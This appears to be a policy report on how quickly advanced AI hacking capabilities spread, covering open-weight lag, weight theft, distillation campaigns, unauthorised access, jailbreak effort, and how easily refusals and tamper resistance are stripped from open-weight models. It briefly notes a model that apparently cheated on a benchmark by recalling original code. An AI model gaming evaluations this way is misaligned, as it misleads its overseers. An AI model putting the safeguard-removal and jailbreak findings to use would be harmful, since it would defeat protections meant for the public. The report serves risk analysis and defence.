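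Followers seem closest to the leading models at finding flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes tests by two security companies in which GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at finding flaws and investigating incidents. Epoch AI notes that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Withholding a model may therefore delay attackers very little in finding flaws, but by several months in exploiting them. In Commey's terms, s is higher for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

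GLM-5.3 is further behind in tests of whole attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents. It completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models began to make similar progress eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Even if GLM-5.3 completed those three scenarios every time, its average would be 23%. On the same benchmark, Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs and Mythos 5 completed 37%. This comparison assumes that Irregular has not changed the scenarios between tests.

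### Has anyone matched Mythos Preview?

All of these lags measure how long others took to match past closed models, but a defender wants to know how long today's best model will stay ahead. AISI warned in July that its figure could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 provided the first real test of this a month later.

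Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores on the hacking index:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 had clearly matched the closed model GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, after holding them back for two weeks, so the lag was just under six months. Epoch AI's published figure is six to seven months. Counting back that far from the end of August gives late January to late February, before GPT-5.4 existed. The figure makes more sense counted back from mid-October, when Epoch AI released it. That gives a date between the releases of GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, consistent with GLM-5.3's score,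 which falls between theirs.

So part of the six to seven months is time that had passed since August. The lag grows every month until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. An estimate made just after such a release will be shorter than one made just before the next, even if developers are progressing at the same rate as before.

By October, no open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's score on this index. But GLM-5.3 was only five points short, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on few tests. At least one other company, OpenAI, had passed Mythos Preview with a closed model, GPT-6 Astra.

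Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, writing of models similar to Mythos Preview that "those models have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but two weeks earlier CAISI had independently rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

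The index and Anthropic's statement are compatible, because an adequate substitute doesn't need the same score. In October, Epoch AI's researchers showed that GLM-5.3 can turn security fixes into attacks. They gave it fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A person only had to open a web page for the attacker to read the files on their computer. This was easier than finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, because the model could use the fixes to locate the flaws.

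In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If GLM-5.3 counts, the first open-weight one arrived sooner than that, about three months after the forecast and less than five months after Mythos Preview. It is too early to judge the forecast for the other companies, since by the autumn the evaluations supported it only for OpenAI and, less certainly, Z.ai. The first open-weight model matters most to defenders because every attacker can use the same published weights.

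A forecast based on past lags would have given an even later date. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. On that estimate, ordinary closed models would have reached its level around November 2026, and open-weight models that trailed the trend by another four to seven months would have reached it between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 came close in August 2026. A single case can't show that lags will keep shrinking, but a defender relying on the historical average would have expected at least six months more than they got.

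### Why the estimates can mislead

Developers have models before they release them, so measurements of the lag usually start too late. Epoch AI's hacking index includes an early internal version of Mythos Preview as well as the version that selected defenders received in April. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. Capabilities therefore take longer to spread than the measured lag. Outsiders can use the extra time to prepare only if the developer tells them about the capability.

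Developers can train on public benchmark questions, on purpose or by accident, which makes followers look closer to the leading models than they are. The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that this may hide about four months of the lag. Models can also score higher by remembering code from training. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which can reveal what was changed. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it inflates scores for both open and closed models. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the code in training.

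Other errors make followers look further behind than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker can retrain such a model for hacking and build better tools around it. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. These errors may explain some of the longer lag on private benchmarks, so the four months attributed to tuning are an upper estimate.

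Attackers may be able to use a model before its weights are released, or only some time afterwards. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The model's safeguards did not stop AISI and CAISI from using it for hacking tasks, so an attacker could have started with the service. An attacker who downloads the weights still has to find hardware, set the model up to work on its own and learn what it does well. Ament and colleagues had working Firefox attacks within two months of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but they are specialists in testing AI models and attacked browsers under controlled conditions. A criminal gang would probably need longer, especially against a network that people are monitoring. AISI's simulations leave out this monitoring.

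## How quickly can a model be copied or reconstructed from its outputs?

An attacker who can copy a model doesn't have to wait for anyone to build another. Someone with access to the weights file can copy it in hours. *Distillation*, which means training a new model on the outputs of the original, takes months but doesn't require the file. Attackers can also use the developer's own service without permission, starting the day the model is released and continuing until the developer stops them. The fastest available route determines the delay, so closing one route sometimes adds only a week or two.

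### Copying the weights

The weights of GLM-5.3 take up about 756 gigabytes in the format that most people would run, according to JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*. A connection that carries one gigabit per second would transfer them in 756 × 8 = 6,048 seconds, or about an hour and 41 minutes. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours. Anyone who has a copy can make more. A developer can delete its own files, sue, or ask websites to remove theirs, but it can't delete copies on other people's disks.

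Meta's LLaMA models leaked a week after their restricted release in February 2023, when someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. By mid-March, a programmer had written software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had trained that model on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models, for less than $600 in total. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

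Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview is harder to undo in this way, because the participants use the model through a service and never hold the weights. A thief would have to take the file from Anthropic or from a cloud company that runs the model for it. The research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), ranks protection against such theft by the strongest attacker it would probably stop:

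| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

RAND expected the highest level to take years of further work. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections that correspond roughly to level 3. They were meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but Anthropic did not claim that they would stop a state agency that had singled it out. One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so a larger file takes longer to steal. At an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, copying GLM-5.3 would take 70 days. As with a vault door, the barrier has to hold only until someone notices and reacts.

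In October 2026 outside researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agent got in through another company's software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) gives Anthropic's account, in which the researchers saw data from sales, human resources and IT, including some Slack messages, but no model weights, source code or customer conversations. Anthropic said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. The test shows how quickly an AI agent can find a weakness in a well-funded company's office systems, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly one could reach the model weights.

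Outsiders can't easily estimate how often model theft succeeds, because an intelligence agency that had stolen a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

### Running a copy

Anyone who has a model file still needs machines with enough memory to hold it. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold about 3% of GLM-5.3, while eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips are enough for the whole model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (chips built for AI) for Kimi K3, and Commey points out that there is still a large gap between "downloadable" and "usable" for anyone without such equipment.

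The 64-chip recommendation overstates the obstacle, though. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) explains that it applies to production, meaning a service with many users. An attacker may need to serve only one. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a working set-up with 16 chips, and AMD has published instructions for running the model on eight of its own chips. People also compress models after release. *GLM-5.3-W4A8* is a version of GLM-5.3 about half the original size, and its makers measured no loss of accuracy on the tests they ran.

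Renting chips is cheaper than buying them. Renting one Nvidia B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, eight chips cost about $58 an hour, or $41,000 for a continuous month, and 64 cost about $330,000 a month. A bill of $41,000 would put off most lone amateurs, but a gang that extorts hospitals could pay it, and might need the chips for only a few days.

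Finding hardware doesn't necessarily add to the delay. Commey notes that the times for sequential steps add up, while preparations done in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. Suppose an attacker needs three weeks to rent and set up machines and four hours to download a model. An attacker who starts on the day of publication waits three weeks, but if the developer has announced the date in advance, they can have the machines ready and wait four hours. Moonshot gave eleven days' notice for Kimi K3.

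### Using the service without permission

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had used Mythos Preview regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's one source, who was unnamed, supported the account with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the company had no indication that the activity went further. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking.

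For those few people, the restriction lasted less than a day. This still did far less damage than a leak of the weights would have, because they had no copy to pass on and could use the model only as long as the supplier's systems let them. Anthropic could also cut them off once it knew of them. Unauthorised use therefore ends the delay only for a small group, and perhaps only for a while. But a single dangerous answer can be enough for some kinds of misuse, and users keep that answer after they lose access.

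### Learning from a model's answers

Companies can also use a service to build a rival to it. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer can also have the stronger model score its own model's answers, then use the scores as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trial and error. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

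The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude models and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it traced to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking other answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers |
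| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, using tools |

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, so it could see how MiniMax responded to the release of a new Claude model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model. A company already set up for distillation can evidently start within a day of a release, and most of the delay comes from collecting the model's answers and training on them.

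Anthropic competes with all three companies and campaigns for chip controls that would hinder them, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It says it identified them with high confidence from account data, and that other firms confirmed some of the identifications. Google also reported that one actor had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to extract how it works, according to Fast Company Middle East. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning, a case that Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the most prominent so far. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and finds that the use of American models' outputs is growing more sophisticated.

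### How much distillation explains

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders with far less computing power. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay tentatively concludes that distillation probably cuts the computing needed by a factor of several, which makes up for much of a tenfold disadvantage but not all of it.

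DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3% and a distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 92.8%. On PhD-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the same distilled model scored 49.1%. How much ability a distilled model keeps evidently depends on the subject, so a rival that has copied a model's mathematical ability may still lack much of its knowledge. OpenAI's small "mini" models, which Epoch AI believes are distilled, are worse than the originals at recalling facts, but in direct comparisons people preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

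Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, are enough to distil R1. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

This helps explain how Kimi K2.5 almost matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing. At the pace measured for image recognition, six months of better methods would account for a factor of only about 1.6, leaving a factor of about seven for distillation and everything else. "Several times" might cover most of that, but Epoch AI's figures are too rough to tell. Ordinary imitation also contributes. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information. OpenAI's rivals likewise built reasoning models within months of seeing that it could be done.

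Epoch AI also gives reasons why a follower cannot fully catch up through distillation. A student model much smaller than its teacher loses ability, and reasoning well across many settings seems to require the student's own trial and error. A developer can also restrict its best model to internal use or to selected customers. But a follower who wants only one narrow ability can cut the computing needed by much more than severalfold. This matters for misuse because a criminal doesn't need a model that is good at everything.

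An April 2026 White House memorandum said that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample.

Kimi K3 seemed to support the memorandum. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored 32% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so anyone who distils Claude through its public service collects plenty of good code but hardly any exploits. AISI and CAISI tested the American models without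 those filters, so they measured an ability that customers rarely see.

If this is right, a filter delays misuse twice, once by refusing the attacker and again by keeping the refused material out of the next open-weight model. It remains a hypothesis, because exploits are also harder than most tasks, and a weaker model would do badly at them however its developer had trained it. GLM-5.3, which builds exploits far better than GLM-5.2, also fits the hypothesis poorly. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own description of the model, says that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that its hacking ability grew faster than expected as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Z.ai doesn't say how much of that training used other companies' outputs. But if most of it was trial and error on programming tasks, filters on American models can delay this ability only briefly.

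### The measures of late 2026

Distillation is not illegal, so developers have relied mainly on their own defences. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. It also separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) noted that the US government had not by then put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation.

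Ben Thompson, a technology analyst quoted in Willison's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026), considers distillation nearly impossible to stop because it consists only of asking a model questions. He wants the law to stop American companies from forbidding it, so that American open-weight developers can benefit too.

The first sign that the defences have an effect came in November, when Z.ai missed the planned release of its next large model, GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is one anonymous source on one model, and companies miss release dates for many reasons. On 23 November, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. The safeguards may therefore have delayed one way of building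 a better model while the company found another.

The US government restricted access to computing power instead. Export controls had limited sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences where such data centres would supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and the developers' defences as a simultaneous clampdown. The two measures reinforce each other because a company needs chips to train on the answers it has collected.

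According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. With yearly releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so its average lag behind the frontier would grow by three months if each release were as close to the frontier as before. The lag would grow by more if Moonshot also had to train weaker models. But the lag of the best open-weight model available to attackers would grow only if all other open-weight developers slowed down too.

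These reports appeared a week after the rule took effect, so they are forecasts. As Commey observes, chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained.

### What closing one route achieves

In Commey's model, the first route to succeed ends the delay, so if the routes are independent and each succeeds at a constant rate, the combined rate is the sum of their rates.

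Take three invented rates for a model that an attacker wants. Independent work by another developer produces an adequate substitute at a rate of 1.5 a year, distillation at 1.0 and theft of the weights at 0.2. The probability that a route has not yet succeeded after x years is e^(−rate × x). The attacker still has nothing only if all three have failed, so the probabilities multiply:

e^(−1.5x) × e^(−1.0x) × e^(−0.2x) = e^(−2.7x)

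The total rate is 2.7 a year, so the average wait is 12/2.7, or 4.4 months. If perfect security made theft impossible, the total would fall to 2.5 and the average wait would rise to 4.8 months, giving the developer about eleven more days.

| Change | Total rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 4.4 months |
| No theft | 2.5 | 4.8 months |
| No distillation | 1.7 | 7.1 months |
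| Independent work and distillation both half as fast | 1.45 | 8.3 months |
| No independent work | 1.2 | 10 months |

With these numbers, halving the speed of two fast routes, as chip controls might, gains more time than completely blocking either theft or distillation. Any measure that left the fastest route untouched would add little delay.

Developers still need to keep their weights secure. Theft is rare in the example because the weights are already well guarded. If weaker protection raised the rate of theft from 0.2 to 2 a year, the total rate would be 4.5 a year and the average wait would fall to 2.7 months.

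Weight security adds the most delay when the leader is far ahead. Suppose that rivals would need five years on average to match a company's model, a rate of 0.2 per year, and that the company offers the model to so few customers that distillation succeeds at a rate of only 0.1. With theft at 0.2 as before, the average wait is 24 months. Without theft it is 40 months, so the same security improvement that gained eleven days in the first case now gains 16 months. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders can't distill it, and theft may be the only quick way to copy it.

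A stolen model also has all the original's abilities, including those its developer has not yet discovered or built filters for, while a model produced by distillation or independent work may be only just good enough for the attacker's purpose.

The rates also differ between attackers. Theft may be the fastest route for a state agency, but an agency that steals a model has little reason to share it, so its success hardly shortens the wait for a criminal gang, which needs someone to publish the weights. The gang's main source is independent developers who release their models openly, and better security at the leading company does little to change that.

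The three routes partly depend on one another. Answers collected from a leading model speed up a rival's own research, and one published model can serve as the starting point for many others. Blocking distillation might therefore slow independent work too, which would make blocking more valuable than it appears in the table.

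## How long do safeguards built into a model hold?

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, an expert needed about seven hours to get past the safeguards of one of the better-protected closed models. That delay is a minor nuisance to a professional, but it may make someone with little skill or patience give up. Attackers can often get past the safeguards of open-weight models with hardly any trouble.

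### Four kinds of safeguard

Besides trained refusals, filters and monitoring, developers can use two less familiar safeguards. *Tamper resistance* is extra training meant to make the model hard for others to retrain for harmful uses. *Data filtering* removes dangerous material from a model's training text so that the model never learns it.

| Safeguard | What the developer can repair on its own service | What happens once the weights are public |
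|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Retrain the model and replace it for every user | Users can remove them, and old copies stay in use |
| Filters and monitoring | Update filters, ban accounts, withdraw the model | Users can run the model without them |
| Tamper resistance | Rarely needed, since users can't alter the weights | It stays in the file until someone undoes it |
| Data filtering | Retrain the model, block dangerous documents that users supply | The gap in knowledge stays, but users can try to fill it |

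Filters, monitoring and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. AISI notes that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses that control. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still filter what its own customers do, but an attacker can run the model elsewhere. If the developer later releases a corrected version, people can keep using the old one.

### Closed models

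The clearest published measurements of attackers' effort come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute's testers looked for *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in two leading models released six months apart. They used requests related to biological weapons. The earlier model took an expert ten minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known weakness was enough. The later one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

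That is a large improvement, but it was measured on only two models and in one of the best-defended subjects. The testers also found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Once someone has found such a jailbreak, further requests take little effort until the developer fixes the weakness. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop one.

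Expert hours may become a worse measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If criminals build similar tools, they will need less expertise, and the remaining obstacles will be computing costs and the risk of losing their accounts.

OpenAI has published newer figures, but they measure refusals rather than hours. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the tests exclude the filters OpenAI uses in production, so customers face more obstacles. It adds that the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak tests were designed to defeat earlier GPT models, which makes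 the improvement look larger than it would against new attacks. To limit this problem, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training.

Even a high refusal rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 2.4 attempts on average against a model that refuses 59% of the time, and about 12 against one that refuses 91.5%. The second model would withstand 20 attempts in a row only 17% of the time (0.915^20). OpenAI therefore also runs a stricter test, which a model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts.

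Monitoring makes refusals much more useful. If each failed attempt carried a 20% chance of a ban, the attacker would succeed before being banned 78% of the time against the weaker refusals, but only 32% against the stronger ones. A banned attacker can open another account, but that takes time and money.

OpenAI also investigates new attacks around the clock and checks new models against the jailbreaks it has already found. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers risky. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive security work, and that it expected this to happen more often at launch than it wanted in the long run.

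### Why protection is uneven

More capable models are not reliably better protected. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with their resistance to attack, and found that ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort a company put into its defences mattered more. Some recent models failed against simple attacks that anyone could look up, while others resisted specialists for many hours.

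Protection also varies by subject. Davies, a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies have concentrated on biology, and some of their filters cover nothing else. Biology may also be easier to defend, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask for help with the most dangerous steps. In hacking, defenders and attackers often ask the same questions, so a strict filter obstructs both.

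Stronger safeguards at one company don't delay an attacker who can do the same job with a rival's poorly protected model. They matter most while the company's model is clearly ahead of the others, or against attackers who use only the best-known services.

### Open-weight models

Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's July 2026 hacking tests of open-weight models. The exception was a few refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were easy to overcome. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

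In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal safeguards from models in two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and recorded how many dangerous requests each model answered before and after. They also gave the models a multiple-choice test of harmless biology relevant to weapons.

The original Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests about biology, and the modified versions answered up to 95%. Scores on the biology test hardly changed, ranging from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. Guessing would score 25%. The refusals had blocked access to the models' biology knowledge without removing it.

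Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two numbers to estimate how much dangerous help a model can give. If the smallest and largest models both answered 95% of requests, they would score 0.52 and 0.81, whereas most of the original models scored below 0.05. Removing the safeguards therefore makes more dangerous help available from a larger model, and a developer that tests only the protected version will miss the difference. The estimate is rough because a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones. The models also date from 2024 and had only ordinary refusal training.

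Removing the safeguards took little computing power. One of the two methods lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the other barely affected it, so an attacker can remove the safeguards and still have a model that answers these questions nearly as well.

Tamper resistance is meant to prevent this, but so far it has held only briefly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that others could consistently undo such protections within several hundred training steps, often fewer. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and training a model from scratch takes many thousands.

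### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model resists misuse better if it never learned the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

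The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had kept out of their training. The models still substantially resisted this after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. The University of Oxford (2025) compares that much text to 25,000 scientific papers.

This is the best published result for a safeguard that remains in the weights, but it does not translate into months of delay. The 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the models' original training text. By a common rule of thumb, a model of this size could train on that much text in about nine hours on one modern data-centre chip. The experiment shows that this small amount of training falls short, but not how much would be enough. Gathering the text and learning how to use it may take an attacker more effort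 than the computing.

The models were also small, roughly a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and the researchers did not train them to compete with the best models of their size. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the text that remains.

Filtering training data protects less when a user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool retrieved it. A second safeguard, added after the main training, helped, but a combined attack defeated every defence they tested. This weakness matters more now that models routinely search the internet and read long documents.

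Later studies of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have been less encouraging. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that further training could sometimes undo it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* gives the example of Evo 2, a genetic sequence model whose developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Anyone can train the published model further on sequences from public databases. GovAI cites two 2025 studies that demonstrated this weakness, and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

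These studies do not repeat O'Brien's experiment, so they do not contradict it, but they suggest that filtering lasts longer when the missing material is hard to find or takes a lot of training to absorb. Filtering would probably do less against hacking, because hacking skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming. A developer could hardly leave those skills out and still sell a useful coding model.

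### When a removable safeguard is worth having

Safeguards that skilled people can strip from an open-weight model may still be useful if some of those who would misuse the model lack the skills to do so and can't easily get help from someone who has them. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards and lose nothing. Under that assumption, the safeguards are worth having if the casual misuse they deter outweighs the hindrance to legitimate defenders. The full comparison also includes the benefits that other users lose and any difference in permanent losses.

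Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Without safeguards, casual misuse would do 10 units of harm a year, and defenders would use the model to prevent 20 units of harm from other attacks. Safeguards would deter 60% of the casual misuse, preventing 6 units of harm. They would also make defenders 10% less effective, allowing 2 more units of harm from other attacks, and other users would lose benefits worth 1 unit. The net benefit would be 3 units a year. Professional attackers would do the same harm with or without the safeguards, so they don't affect the result.

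The gain disappears if the safeguards deter only 30% of casual misuse or make defenders 25% less effective. It is also smaller for a model that few people would casually misuse even without safeguards.

Commey assumes, for illustration, values of 62% for deterrence and 13% for the hindrance to defenders. Across 2,048 combinations of these and other inputs, publishing the weights with safeguards was the best of four policies in 43.6% of combinations, and publishing with minimal restrictions was best in 6.8%. But deterrence was at least 30% in every combination, so the analysis omits the case in which safeguards deter almost nobody, which matters most to someone who thinks removable safeguards are useless. No study has measured how much casual misuse removable safeguards deter.

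### When someone publishes a modified copy

Even safeguards that are hard to remove can stop deterring misuse once one skilled person removes them and publishes the modified model. After that, an unskilled user only has to find a copy and a way to run it.

Suppose 200 people can modify a newly published model, and each has a 1% chance per month of doing so and sharing the result. Together they would release about 2 modified copies a month, so the first would appear after about two weeks on average. If tamper resistance or data filtering reduced the number of capable people to 10, the rate would fall to 0.1 a month and the average wait would rise to ten months. Such a safeguard can be worthwhile even if some experts can still defeat it.

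The person who publishes the copy need not have bad intentions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Dombrowski and colleagues note that such a user might publish the adapted model or offer it as a service, which would give malicious users access. Other people deliberately share models that have no restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute cites a security company's 2025 report about a platform that offers "uncensored" language models.

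In the earlier example, suppose a modified copy appears after six months and the safeguards then deter nobody. By that time, society has gained 1.5 units from the safeguards. If defenders also switch to the modified copy, the safeguards stop hindering them and society keeps that gain. But a hospital or a bank may refuse to run a model altered by a stranger. If defenders and other users all stay with the official version, society loses 3 units a year because of the safeguards, which cancels the gain after another six months.

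An attack on a closed model can spread the same way, since whoever finds a universal jailbreak can post it online. But the developer can also read the post and fix the weakness for every user at once.

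## What have delayed releases achieved so far?

The best-documented delay was in 2019, when OpenAI took 264 days to fully release its text generator GPT-2. The delays in 2026 lasted between 11 and 19 days, except for that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has opened up gradually since April. Nobody has shown that any of these delays prevented an attack, though some produced useful research or better safeguards.

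### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages, on 14 February 2019. The model could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, and about half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuse the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam, phishing and abuse.

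OpenAI first published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, and withheld the training data and code. It released the three larger versions over the next nine months.

| Number of weights | Published | Share of the full size |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | 8% |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 23% |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 50% |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 100% |

The company knew others could copy the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give AI researchers time to discuss the implications of such systems. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. As MIT Technology Review recounts, the plan to publish in stages came in May.

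Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 by early June. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy's own account, puts the work at about 200 hours and the cloud bills at €600 to €800. Google donated the expensive part, a cluster of its AI chips that trained the model in about a week. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to, but decided against it. The copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original. In an *Addendum*, Leahy judged that it was probably less dangerous than OpenAI's smallest model, but someone could use it as a shortcut to a better one.

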